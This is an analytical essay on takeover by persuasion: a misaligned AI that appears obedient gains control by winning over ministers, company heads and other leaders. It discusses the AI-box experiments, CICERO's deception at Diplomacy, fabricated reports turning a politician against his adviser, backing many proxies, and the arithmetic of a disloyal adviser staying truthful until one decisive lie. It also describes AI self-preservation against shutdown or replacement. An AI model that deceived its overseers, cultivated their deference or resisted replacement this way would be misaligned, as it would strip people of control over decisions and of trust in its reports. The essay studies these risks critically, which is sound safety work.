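# Persuading people in power as a route to AI takeover without force

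## What it would mean to take over by persuasion

In a takeover by persuasion, an AI system would take control from humans by persuading rulers, officials or company heads to want what serves its goals. The system would seem obedient, but its goals would differ from the ones its makers intended. The people it persuaded would hand over power through their own lawful decisions. Nobody has observed such a takeover, and writers on AI safety disagree about whether one could happen, partly because they use the same words for different things.

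In an invented case, the energy minister of a mid-sized country takes on an AI adviser. In its first winter, the adviser predicts a gas shortage that her civil servants miss. Over the next six years, it is right about a pipeline contract, a strike and the price of electricity before two elections. She overrules it twice and regrets it both times. Its recommendations sometimes include a small item that enlarges its own role, such as letting it draft the tenders, read other ministries' files, or balance the grid at night without an engineer's signature. Each item is defensible, and most save money. By the seventh year, the minister is sincerely and ably making the case in cabinet for a law that gives the system standing authority over the grid and forbids ministers to suspend it in an emergency, arguing that ministers panic. Parliament passes the law. Nobody has threatened her, and she could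 not identify anything false in the advice.

One ministry is not the world, but suppose that the same thing happens in defence, finance and the regulation of AI itself. Four conditions would make the result a takeover by persuasion:

1. The system is misaligned, which means that its goals differ from those its developers and users intend.
2. It appears obedient.
3. It works through decision-makers, people whose decisions bind an institution, such as a head of government, a minister, a general or a company chief.
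4. Nobody can undo the result. AI systems have gained lasting control over major decisions, and humans can no longer take it back.

Takeover by persuasion requires a system that is misaligned but appears obedient. An aligned system would just be a good adviser with too much work, and the minister would switch off a system that seemed disobedient within the first year. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a standard argument for why misalignment and apparent obedience might occur together. Systems are commonly trained on human ratings of their behaviour, which rewards whatever looks good to the raters. In one experiment the paper cites, a simulated claw trained this way to grab a ball learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be holding it. A far more capable system that could predict what its supervisors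 look for might behave well wherever they look, and so appear aligned without being so. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second path, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and safety testing but different behaviour once it is in use. Both papers argue that such systems could arise and could cause an irreversible loss of human control. Neither presents a system with a hidden political programme, and the 2022 paper acknowledges that part of its reasoning concerns things no one has yet cleanly observed.

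The condition about decision-makers rules out a system that hacks into the grid. It also rules out one that only floods the public with propaganda, though an AI may well put pressure on a leader through other people. In a scenario from a 2026 post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a politician hears the same false claim from the AI, a chief of staff, a think-tank report and constituents' emails, and AI systems have helped shape nearly all of these messages.

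A takeover differs from ordinary influence because it can't be reversed. Many ministers have depended on an adviser whom their successors then dismissed. In the invented case, the clause that forbids suspension matters more than the seven years of advice before it. But a later parliament could repeal even that clause if it still had the will to do so and the engineers to run the grid by hand.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

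Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or wants through communication, whether honest or not. An adviser that changes a minister's mind by showing her a sound forecast has persuaded her. Manipulation is persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their judgement. Coercion is getting one's way through violence, threats, or seizing systems by hacking. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* treats deception as a third kind of problematic influence, alongside manipulation and coercion, but here it counts as manipulation.

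A board game supplies a real example of manipulation. Meta built a system called CICERO to play *Diplomacy*, a game of alliances and conquest, and meant it to be largely honest. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went through its game records and found that, playing France, it had agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England to defend that same sea, and, once England believed the promise, told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. The human player of England made a free decision, within the rules, on the strength of a lie. (*Diplomacy* rewards lying, of course, so the episode says little about how often a system would lie in an office.)

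In practice, persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation and deception. The 2026 post suggests that a persuasive system need not lie much, since it can highlight some evidence and leave out the rest. Suppose that the minister's adviser sends her twelve accurate reports on failures by human grid operators and none on its own failures. It is unclear whether this is persuasion or manipulation, because every report is true and every competent adviser selects what to pass on. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others for some purpose other than the truth. This definition would cover the twelve reports if they left her with a false picture and the system had chosen them for that effect, but applying it requires knowing why the system chose them. Everyday usage doesn't settle the matter either. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, quoted in the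 University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, gives persuading people to eat better as an example of manipulation put to good use, but many people would just call that persuasion.

The line between persuasion and coercion also blurs late in the story, when the adviser tells the minister that hospitals will lose power within two days if she suspends it. The warning is accurate because she closed the manual control rooms on the adviser's earlier recommendation. The same words can be a forecast or a threat, and these feel like a threat because the adviser arranged the facts that make them true. In such mixed cases, the useful test is which step was decisive. The takeover was persuasive if humans lost control when they passed the law, whatever came later, and coercive if they lost it when the system held the hospitals hostage.

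### Changing beliefs and changing ends

A leader can come to "want what the system wants" in two ways. The minister may keep all her original goals (cheap power, no blackouts, re-election) and form new beliefs about how to achieve them. Or her goals may change, so that she comes to think rule by AI systems is good in itself. The second change sounds much harder to bring about, and a lot of scepticism about persuasion is aimed at it.

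A takeover may require changing only people's beliefs, not their values. In a scenario from the 2026 post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, the AI wants a busy politician to believe that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. The politician already wants loyal staff, so this one false belief is enough to remove somebody who might have objected to the next step. The author expects powerful systems to get most people to do things slightly outside the range of respectable opinion, but does not expect them to convince anyone that one plus one is three, and doubts that they would need to. When a commenter asked what concrete belief would be catastrophic that human advisers could not already have planted, the author had no particular guess, but replied that many decisions might be catastrophic together even if none was alone. That is possible, but the reply doesn't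 explain how such decisions would add up to a catastrophe.

Another commenter on the same post had the more radical change in mind, a change in someone's goals, and compared extreme persuasion to falling in love with a person you know is a bad match. Whether persuasion changes a leader's goals or only her beliefs affects how long it has to last. A leader who has been misled still has her old goals, so she has good reason to reverse course if she learns the truth. False beliefs therefore have to last only until an irreversible step has been taken, but they are fragile until then. A leader whose goals have changed would not want to go back even if she knew all the facts.

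### Formal and real authority

A minister can sign every decision without controlling what is decided. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. When a subordinate knows much more than the boss, the boss keeps formal authority but the subordinate holds real authority. Aghion and Tirole observe that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

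In their model a principal and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates, or choose none. Some projects are bad enough that neither party would pick one blind. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to her. If the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead, she gets α*B* on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far his interests agree with hers. She learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, at a cost *g*(*E*) that climbs ever more steeply, and he learns it with probability *e*. If she keeps the formal right to decide, her expected payoff is

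*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and picks her own favourite. The second covers the cases in which only he is informed. He proposes his favourite, and she approves it because α*B* is better than nothing and choosing blindly might be disastrous. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. The subordinate holds real authority with probability (1 − *E*) · *e*.

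Some made-up numbers show how quickly this grows. If the minister understands one question in ten for herself and her adviser understands nine in ten, the adviser decides in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. If their interests agree only halfway (α = 0.5), she gets 0.505*B* on average, before subtracting the effort of her own study, against 0.1*B* if she acted alone. She is about five times better off, despite losing control of four decisions in five. This can happen even if the minister is neither foolish nor weak-willed and the adviser has no gift for rhetoric.

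Aghion and Tirole list several things that raise a subordinate's real authority, including overload, urgent decisions, and a superior's reputation for staying out of small matters. All three tend to apply to ministers. The subordinate's authority also depends on whether the information is "hard", meaning the other party can check it without effort or expense once she has it, or "soft", meaning it amounts to a bare suggestion. An adviser whose reasoning is too advanced for the minister's whole staff to follow provides mostly soft information.

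The model was made for firms and bureaucracies, and it fits the AI case imperfectly in two ways. First, it assumes that both parties know α. An adviser that only appears obedient can make the minister think α is higher than it is. It can do this for years while giving honest advice, if its interests match hers on pipelines and differ only on the law that forbids suspending it. She then learns little from its pipeline advice about whether to trust it on that law. Second, a principal with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate, so real authority alone falls short of takeover. Takeover would also require either what Aghion and Tirole call delegation, in which the subordinate receives the right to decide and the principal cannot overrule him, or a situation in which she keeps the right but has lost any practical means of using it.

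Approval of this sort can gradually become deference, which means acting on an adviser's judgement without checking it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, raises the prospect that people who treat these systems as assistants and colleagues will come to trust them, seek their advice and defer to them. Not everyone counts deference as persuasion. A critic in the comments on the 2026 post thought it odd to write about "extremely persuasive" AI when the trouble described was a temptation to defer to competence. The objection is reasonable, because a minister who signs a page she has not read has not changed her mind about its contents. But something had to convince her that she didn't need to read it, and a misaligned system that fosters that conviction in order to use it later is persuading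 her in the sense defined above.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, its uses include escaping human control, winning support and encouraging the courses of action that the system prefers. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. In his main scenario, persuasion plays a supporting role. The system pretends to be docile while it prepares, and then acts openly, perhaps by killing everyone who could oppose it. The AI-box experiments, role-plays in which a person playing a confined AI tries to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it, rest on a similar idea, that an AI would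 use persuasion to escape and force afterwards.

Later writers gave persuasion a larger role. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a post that predates the 2026 one, argued that persuasion might pose dangers somewhat distinct from the usual story of a power-seeking machine. Its author was unsure whether to call it a separate threat, an instance of the alignment problem, or a background change in how the world works. In a 2023 CNN interview that Park and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that an AI much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation because it would have learned it from people.

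In the best-known statement of the idea, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to very strange outcomes. The press reported the post within days, as in Lee (2023), *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Altman gave no definition or evidence, but the claim matters because it reverses Bostrom's picture. If persuasion comes early, a system might be able to persuade a head of government while it was still unable to win any kind of fight. For the claim to be testable, superhuman persuasion has to mean persuading people much better than the best human persuaders can in real conditions, not only in an experiment.

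### A human who uses AI to seize power

A general who has an AI system write his propaganda and plan his coup is a different case, because the system does what he intends and a human ends up in charge. Two years after his post, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman made a similar distinction between bad people using AI and misaligned AI taking over on purpose. He said he found a third possibility scarier, in which the whole world talks to one model and the model, without intending to, subtly convinces everybody of something. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade.

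Some cases fall awkwardly in between. The 2026 post allows that a foreign state might tamper with a model's training and give it a secret loyalty. To the minister, such a system would look exactly like a misaligned one, since its goals are not those that she or its developer intended, and the signs that might reveal it could well be the same. The two cases differ in who holds power afterwards. If the foreign state can still give the system orders, humanity has not lost power to an AI, although the minister's country has lost much of its own power to the foreign state.

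Opinion on takeover by persuasion divides roughly four ways. Some hold that a superhuman persuader could win over any leader it could talk to. Others think an AI adviser would not need eloquence to get its way if it had earned trust through a long record of being right. A third group thinks authority can pass gradually to AI systems through ordinary reliance, without any plan, a process known as gradual disempowerment. A fourth expects leaders and institutions to resist, as they have resisted clever advisers before. These groups disagree about how persuasive a system would have to be, whether people in power can be persuaded in the way volunteers in experiments are, why a misaligned system would choose persuasion over force, and what anyone would notice beforehand.

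## The view that a superhuman persuader could win over any leader

On this view, human beings are insecure systems, in that some sequence of words would change anyone's mind. An AI far better than people at finding such sequences could find one that works on a president. The president's experience and resolve would make the search longer but wouldn't prevent it from succeeding. People who hold the view rarely claim to know what the words would be. If someone can't imagine being persuaded, they reply that this reflects the limits of that person's imagination, which a better mind might not share.

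### The AI-box experiments

Some people proposed keeping a powerful AI on sealed hardware, with only a text channel to its programmers, until they were satisfied that it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, thought it would talk them into releasing it. When supporters of the proposal answered that they could always just say no, he offered in 2002 to play the AI over a private chat, with one of them as gatekeeper, and to pay if he failed to persuade the gatekeeper to release him.

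For the first two games, the players agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, and says he had already followed the ones for the AI player in those games. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the full time but may resist in any way, including by breaking character or flatly refusing. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly lets the AI out, so tricking him into typing the words doesn't count. Inside the story, the AI player decides how every test turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can produce one, and the gatekeeper can't then claim that the cure killed the patients. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent.

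Yudkowsky won the first game, in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and the second, in July, with $20. By his later account, people then offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out, and he played three more games, winning one and losing two. He stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

One win would have been enough to refute the claim Yudkowsky was attacking, that nobody who had firmly resolved to refuse could be persuaded by text in an evening. But the games are very weak evidence of how often such persuasion would work. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample of humanity, three wins in five games would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the sample was far from random. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing AI and said they couldn't imagine losing. He relaxed that policy for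 the later games, but all his opponents cared enough about superhuman AI to spend an evening on it. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Yudkowsky also did better when less money was at stake. He won both games in which release cost the gatekeeper $10 or $20, and one of the three in which it cost far more. The gatekeeper who lost the larger sum later wrote that he had gone in meaning to ignore the money, because he was curious about the method, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real outside motive to win. This may mean that this kind of persuasion weakens when the gatekeeper has a strong reason to refuse, but with only three games at higher stakes, the difference could be chance. A gatekeeper outside the game would also have reasons to open the box as well as to keep it shut, since a real AI might have the cure.

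Yudkowsky defends the secrecy by arguing that a sceptic who read a transcript would say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and learn nothing. He is probably right about sceptics, but the secrecy also means that nobody can tell whether his argument would persuade a wary official or only someone playing the game. A player might, for example, be swayed by the thought that a surprising result would make people take AI risk more seriously. Yudkowsky's only public hint was that he had used no clever trick and had done it the hard way.

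The rules also let the gatekeeper alone decide whether to release the AI, and forbid him to consult friends or a committee. Yudkowsky listed a variant with several gatekeepers but had no time to play it. The persuader therefore has to win over only one person on one question, which is much easier than the political problem. However, the persuader was only human and had one evening, while a minister's adviser might have years.

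Some defenders add that an AI need not usually succeed at persuasion. If it has a 1% chance of talking its keeper into opening all the locks, adding more locks cannot make the box more than 99% secure. The usual reply is that the AI might choose not to try. A prisoner whose life inside is bearable may well turn down a 1% chance of escape if the penalty for failing is execution.

### An adult persuading a child

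Bengio and colleagues make a more general argument for the view. They grant that superhuman persuasion is hard to picture, and suggest imagining an intelligent adult who gets a child to act against the child's interests. The adult knows more, reasons better, manipulates more skilfully and may be willing to ignore ethical limits. They also compare persuasion with Go, in which AI systems won with strategies that the best human players had not foreseen. They argue that people have some defences against manipulation by other people, but that these might not work against methods no person has ever used.

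The analogy explains why a leader's confidence is poor evidence of safety, since the child is confident too. It does not establish that AI could have an equally large advantage over adult humans. That would take experiments and arguments about whether persuasion has a ceiling. Some of adults' influence over children also comes from causes other than skill, because children depend on adults for food and shelter and have learned that adults usually know best. Even with all the listed advantages, adults often fail to persuade a three-year-old to do something as simple as putting on a coat.

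Go is also an awkward comparison because a program can play itself millions of times and learn at once who won, while a persuader can't practise on a real leader this way. A commenter on the online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that a system able to simulate a person accurately enough could try arguments on the copy until one worked. Another reader found this hard to refute but doubted that persuasion depends mainly on arguments. This reader said that Charles Manson held his followers through drugs and power games, and that the same words have different effects when they come from a large frightening man, a small child or an AI.

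Bengio and colleagues argue that persuasion matters because a rogue AI would need people to supply its energy and hardware until robots became as dexterous and common as humans. In a government or company with a strict hierarchy, they say, the AI would only need to influence the leaders, who direct everyone below them. Their example is a dictator who serves the AI's goals in return for technological or political advantages. This looks more like a bargain than irresistible persuasion, because the dictator keeps his own goals and only has to misjudge what he is giving up. The researchers also mention blackmail, but that would be coercion. An AI with this kind of influence could press for more data centres, weaker regulation, more robotics and a further concentration of power, each of which would make the next request easier.

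In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that whoever controls an autocrat controls the empire, and that for an AI to manipulate a paranoid ruler would be "like stealing candy from a baby". He points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens. But in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI that had learned to manipulate an American president might still meet opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press.

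The Roman record is less encouraging for the AI than Harari suggests, because it shows that many people compete to influence a ruler and that a ruler under someone else's control may not last long. Paranoia makes a ruler easy to turn against his generals, but it should also make him suspicious of a new and very powerful adviser. Harari himself tells dictators that they should be terrified of AI.

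Whether concentrated power makes persuasion easier depends on the decision rule and the persuader's skill. Suppose that a system can win over any given person with probability *p*, independently of the others. If a decision needs the consent of *n* people, each of whom can block it, the system succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.9, that is 90% for a lone dictator, 35% for ten people and about 0.5% for fifty. But if ten people decide by majority and six votes are enough, the same persuader succeeds 99.8% of the time, more often than with the dictator. A weaker persuader, with *p* = 0.4, wins over the dictator 40% of the time and the committee only 17%. The size of a voting body therefore protects it only against mediocre persuaders. Requiring the consent of many people or institutions, each able to block the decision, also hinders an excellent one.

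Assuming independence overstates the protection that a large group offers, because people who have been persuaded tend to bring others with them. But it also leaves out the possibility that someone who refuses will report what the system was trying to do. In the group of ten, at *p* = 0.9, the chance that at least one person refuses is 65%. Bengio and colleagues write that some people are harder to persuade than others, so an attempt may leak part of the plan. They think an AI could reduce this risk by building trust first, by merely nudging a person who was already choosing between two options, or by borrowing the methods of spies. They add that a system facing shutdown or replacement might accept the risk of discovery. All of this is plausible, but with the safer methods an AI would work slowly and seek less at a time, losing much of the speed that made superhuman persuasion alarming.

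### Dictators as proof that it can be done

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of its author's argument with a friend. The friend thought that power has something like an efficient market, and that a society adapts to new tricks and pushes back, whereas a computer can be hacked in an instant. The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte had taken over countries, so a superintelligent AI could pick a human proxy and help him do the same. The author uses these examples to show that this route to power is possible, but doesn't expect events to go this way because quicker routes probably exist.

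An obvious objection is that other people limit what even dictators can do. The author replies that Stalin still got the atomic bomb, and that a ruler who can order a country to build whatever he thinks its army needs has enough power for an AI's purposes, because the AI needs him only until it has factories and machines that run without people. This reply seems right but incomplete.

The examples are weaker as evidence about persuasion. Bonaparte's soldiers drove the deputies out of their hall in 1799, and Lenin's party took the capital with armed men and then fought a civil war. Hitler's rise was the closest to a lawful handover, because the president appointed him chancellor and parliament voted to let him make laws without it. But by the time of that vote, police had arrested many Communist deputies and stormtroopers were standing in the building. These careers show that one person can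 acquire enormous power, but not that he can do it by talking. An AI that helped a proxy repeat them would be carrying out a coercive takeover that began with persuasion.

Successful dictators are also a selected sample, so luck may explain their success. The essay replies that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, but an AI can wait for one too, and much of Leninism is advice on making a stable society unstable. AI may also cause the crisis itself, for instance through mass unemployment. The essay also argues that cleverer actors need less luck, and that if luck were everything, dictators would be a random draw from the population. Instead, most of them had an unusually open desire for power, and Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans years in advance.

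The last of these points refutes the idea that dictators rise by pure luck, but it doesn't show that an ambitious person, or an AI behind one, is likely to succeed. Suppose a country of 50 million adults produces one dictator in a generation, always from among the one adult in a thousand who has that kind of ambition. Ambition then makes a person a thousand times likelier than average to become dictator, yet 49,999 of the 50,000 ambitious people fail. The author concedes that most such people do fail. The historical cases can't show how much superhuman advice would improve the odds, because nobody has ever had such advice.

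The friend is partly right about adaptation, since societies do learn. West Germany's 1949 constitution, for example, allowed the courts to ban parties that set out to destroy democracy. But West Germany learned that lesson only after the dictatorship and the war, and learning afterwards doesn't help if nobody can reverse the loss of control. Adaptation protects people only if the early attempts fail, or succeed on a small scale, where others can see them.

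### Backing many proxies

The essay's other answer to the problem of luck is that an AI could support many would-be rulers, drop those who got nowhere and put more effort into those who rose. This changes the claim, because the AI now has to win over only enough of the people who might become leaders, rather than any leader it chooses.

The author argues that an AI could easily find recruits, citing what the essay calls "AI psychosis", cases in which people already act in the interest of a chatbot persona, sometimes wrecking their lives under the delusion that they are historically important. If adults proved too resistant, the author suggests, an AI could start with children, as religions have. The author admits that the people affected so far are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects smarter models to reach others. This evidence shows that a system that talks to a vast public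 will win over some people, but people with such delusions seem unlikely to reach high office, and a child recruited at seven would need about thirty years to reach the cabinet.

Backing more proxies makes it more likely that one reaches real power, but also that one exposes the scheme. If each proxy has a 1% chance of reaching real power, 200 of them give an 87% chance that at least one does. But if each also has a 2% chance of exposing the whole scheme, and exposure ends it, a success comes before an exposure only a third of the time (1 ÷ (1 + 2)), however many proxies the AI adds. The strategy works if exposures are much rarer than successes, or if the loss of one proxy reveals nothing about the rest. Proxies the AI has dropped are a particular problem, since they know something and have no further reason to keep quiet.

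States have tried a version of this with human proxies. Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist, studied American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War and found that most of the covert ones did not stay covert. War on the Rocks (2019) reports that her data include 64 covert cases between 1947 and 1989, and that more than 60% of them failed. In a passage from her book quoted in The Austrian, she counts 39 failures and adds that even where American-backed forces took power, relations with the country did not improve as Washington had hoped. Downes and O'Rourke likewise found, in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, that when one state imposes a new regime on another, relations between them worsen more often than they improve.

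Alexander Downes argues in *Catastrophic Success* that a leader installed by outsiders must satisfy both the patron and the public at home, who usually want different things. Responsible Statecraft (2021) calls this the competing principals problem and reports Downes's finding that such leaders are more likely to lose office by irregular means.

An AI would have some advantages over the CIA. Its proxy might not know he was a proxy, his voters would see no foreign flag behind him, and the AI would be in his office every day. Still, the loyalty problem looks like the most serious objection to the essay. The strategy selects people with an extreme desire for power, then needs them to give that power away. The author says AI surveillance should make it easier for future dictators to control their subordinates, but that concerns the dictator's control of his country, not the AI's control of the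 dictator. The author's best reply is that the proxy never has to give up power knowingly. He orders robots and data centres because he wants a stronger army, and finds out too late that they obey the AI. If so, the AI doesn't need his loyalty, only for him to hold one false belief for a few years, and the final step may well be force.

### The heads of AI companies

The essay argues that a much smaller plan would start with the people who run AI companies, whom it calls the first and most obvious targets. It names Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In its view, such people reached their positions partly because they expect AI to turn out well, and like everyone else they are inclined to favour what they helped to make. Altman has also publicly expressed interest in handing over to an AI chief executive. The companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere and their chat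 services reach nearly a billion people, so a company whose leader had been won over could ship spyware to anyone.

The argument about selection is reasonable, but the essay supports it only with its author's reading of two personalities and offers no case in which a company head was won over by his own system. Company heads also hear constantly about the failures of AI systems and employ staff to look for them. One commenter said that the engineers and security experts who would be most useful to an AI seemed surprisingly resistant to growing attached to chatbots, though the commenter was judging only from people they had happened to see. Shipping spyware is also a form of hacking, so persuasion would only give the AI access, and the rest of the takeover would rely on coercion.

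Another commenter asked what an AI would do if it could persuade anyone but could not yet run a civilisation without people. Someone answered that it would convince everyone that the alignment problem had been solved, speed up the deployment of robots that could keep civilisation running, and then take over. The same person added that events would probably look much the same if alignment really had been solved, except for the takeover.

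The head of an AI company is a better example than the dictators because he would need so little persuading. He already wants alignment to be solved, has competitors who will move ahead if he waits, and can approve the next deployment within his ordinary powers. He would only have to believe a favourable safety report, and a false report might look to him just like a true one.

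## The view that a trusted adviser needs no unusual eloquence

A company head may believe a false safety report from an AI system because the system's last forty reports were right. Some writers think an AI could win over most people in power this way, even if its prose were dry. It would become the most useful adviser they had ever had and ask for little until they stopped checking its work.

Cody Rushing makes the fullest case for this view in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. He has run tabletop exercises designed by the team behind AI 2027, a forecast of very fast AI progress. At one point the players must decide how persuasive AI systems have become once they beat humans at every remote-work task and speed up AI research a hundredfold. Rushing thinks most players guess too low because they imagine a salesman making a pitch. A leader,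 he says, would have every reason to trust the AI and might never notice the one item in its advice that was off.

For his argument, he assumes that the AI is trying hard to convince officials of specific false things, that its developers can't easily train this out of it, that different AI systems may collude, and that nobody has taken precautions. He calls this a pessimistic case and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

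### How the influence would build up

An AI must first reach the leader. Rushing expects this to happen soon, since governments are already adopting AI systems. In January 2026, for example, the American defence secretary announced that the model Grok would join Google's on the Pentagon's network. A politician who refused to use AI would still read memos his staff had written with it. But access alone brings little influence, as is true for many lobbyists.

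The AI then builds a record of good advice. In Rushing's example, it warns a politician about an infrastructure bill and he dismisses the warning. His state later spends $40 million on emergency repairs, his approval rating collapses, and the AI spends hours helping him limit the damage. He concludes that he should listen when the AI objects. That is sensible as a judgment of its competence but not of its loyalty, since a disloyal adviser would also want to keep him in office. Rushing's own list of reasons why people believe a source puts past trustworthiness and past usefulness together as one item, and the politician also connects the two, which benefits the AI.

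The office comes to depend on the AI because checking its advice takes time and finds fewer mistakes as the AI improves. Suppose each check takes a staff member two days. Finding a serious mistake takes twenty days of work if one recommendation in ten contains one, but a thousand days if only one in five hundred does. At that point, a chief of staff with other priorities will cancel the checks, and after some years the staff may no longer know how to do them. A writer for The Cove, an Australian Army website, calls this "intellectual dependency" and considers it the most significant threat that AI poses to defence.

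Rushing adds that people who double-check their AI will move more slowly than competitors who trust theirs, and will lose to them. This seems right for companies racing to release a product and for armies at war. It is less obvious for a head of government, who faces her main rivals at an election every few years and loses little by spending another two weeks on a law about the electricity grid.

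An AI that sorts a leader's post and summarises his documents also controls much of what he reads. It could leave a critical article out of the morning summary, or summarise it so uncharitably that it seemed silly. Private secretaries have always had some of this power. Rushing doubts that the truth would reach the leader anyway, because people often keep false beliefs despite others' attempts to correct them, and cites the tobacco executives who maintained for years that smoking was safe. They are an awkward example, since they had money at stake and some of them probably knew better. However, leaders also hear from colleagues, rivals, journalists and their families, so the AI's control would be partial unless those people relied on it too.

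Rushing thinks that many of them would, and gives the example of the politician whom an AI turns against a longtime adviser. The AI first makes the accusation itself, in its usual helpful tone. Over the next month, the politician's chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work and has left much of his job to his own AI. The politician's AI fabricates a think-tank report with impressive graphs showing that the adviser's foreign policy suggestions have been consistently wrong. Emails arrive, some real and some fake, demanding action on the issue the adviser told the politician to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives him the weakest counterarguments available.

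The leader may hesitate and remember times when the AI was wrong. But it is his cleverest adviser, and people turn to their cleverest adviser when a decision is hard. Rushing thinks that usually there wouldn't even be a moment of doubt, because nothing would distinguish this claim from the other surprising claims that had turned out to be true.

The politician's mistake is to count one source several times. Suppose he thinks at first that there is a 5% chance his adviser is disloyal, and that each piece of evidence is three times as likely if the adviser is disloyal as if he is loyal. Six independent pieces would raise his estimate to about 97%. If all six come from the same AI, they should count as no more than one piece, which would raise it to only about 14%.

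The accused adviser is a weak point in this story because he knows where he was last month, can rebut the think tank's graphs, and presumably has the politician's private number. Rushing expects that if someone walks into the office to object, the politician will treat the visit as one argument against many. That is plausible if the visitor is a stranger but less so if he is a colleague of many years. Journalists also enjoy exposing fabricated reports. A more careful AI would tell the politician only true things, relying on the absences, the real emails and a selection of the adviser's real mistakes.

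Rushing accepts that a second AI could help by exposing the first, if it would try to and was in a position to see the lie. But he is unsure what a politician would do with two brilliant advisers who contradicted each other. The politician might distrust both, pick a favourite, set up a procedure for settling disputes, or dismiss the contradiction as an ordinary AI mistake. The last reaction would be tempting because AI systems do make things up without any plan to deceive. A commenter on the post mentions a British police force that banned visiting Israeli football fans, citing an earlier visit that an AI had invented, and says the police chief resigned.

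Rushing also argues that the AI needs to succeed only occasionally, while humans may need to be constantly vigilant. But each lie, like each extra proxy, adds to the risk of exposure. If each false claim carries a 5% chance of an exposure that people take seriously, an AI that makes five such claims has a 77% chance of avoiding one, and an AI that makes fifty has an 8% chance. The AI would therefore want to lie rarely and choose its moment well.

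### Why a disloyal adviser might tell the truth for ten years

The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In the model, promises don't help, because only actions can show that someone is reliable. People become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. A hidden enemy therefore has a reason to act like a friend until it can gain more by using its reputation to deceive.

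Suppose that a lie told now is worth 1 to a disloyal adviser and ends all its influence. In ten years the leader will make a decision that is worth 50 to it if she still trusts the adviser. The adviser has a discount factor of 0.95, which means that it values something a year away at 95% of the same thing today. Waiting is then worth 50 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 29.9, so the adviser tells the truth. With these invented numbers, it would be willing to wait up to 76 years.

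During the ten years, the leader should learn nothing about its loyalty. Say she starts out 90% confident that the adviser is loyal. If loyal and disloyal advisers both tell the truth every time, a true statement is equally likely to come from either, and she should still be at 90% when the ten years are over. But suppose she assumes that disloyal advisers lie 20% of the time, and she checks one important piece of advice each year. She then reckons that a disloyal adviser had only a 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, chance of a clean record. Her confidence rises to

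0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.107) ≈ 98.8%.

Her arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong about how enemies behave. A longer record would make the mistake worse, because after a hundred true statements she would be practically certain.

A leader who is 98.8% confident that her adviser is loyal can accept much larger risks on its advice than one who is 90% confident. Suppose a decision brings her some gain if the adviser is loyal and some loss if it isn't. At 90% confidence, she should accept the decision only if the loss is less than nine times the gain. At 98.8%, she would accept a loss up to 84 times the gain. A leader who understood this could follow the adviser's recommendations on pipelines for the rest of her career and still refuse to give it any power that she couldn't take back.

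The example assumes that the adviser knows the big decision is coming, that the leader always finds out about a lie, and that one lie ends the adviser's influence. It also assumes that the adviser will still be in its post ten years later, which is doubtful for an AI. If the adviser has a 20% chance of losing its post each year, waiting is worth only about 3.2. If the chance is above roughly 29%, lying at once is worth more than waiting. Developers tend to replace their models much faster than that, so a model that cared only about what it could achieve itself would have little reason to wait. To have good reason to wait, an AI would have to expect its successors to share its goals, or be able to use its position to delay its replacement.

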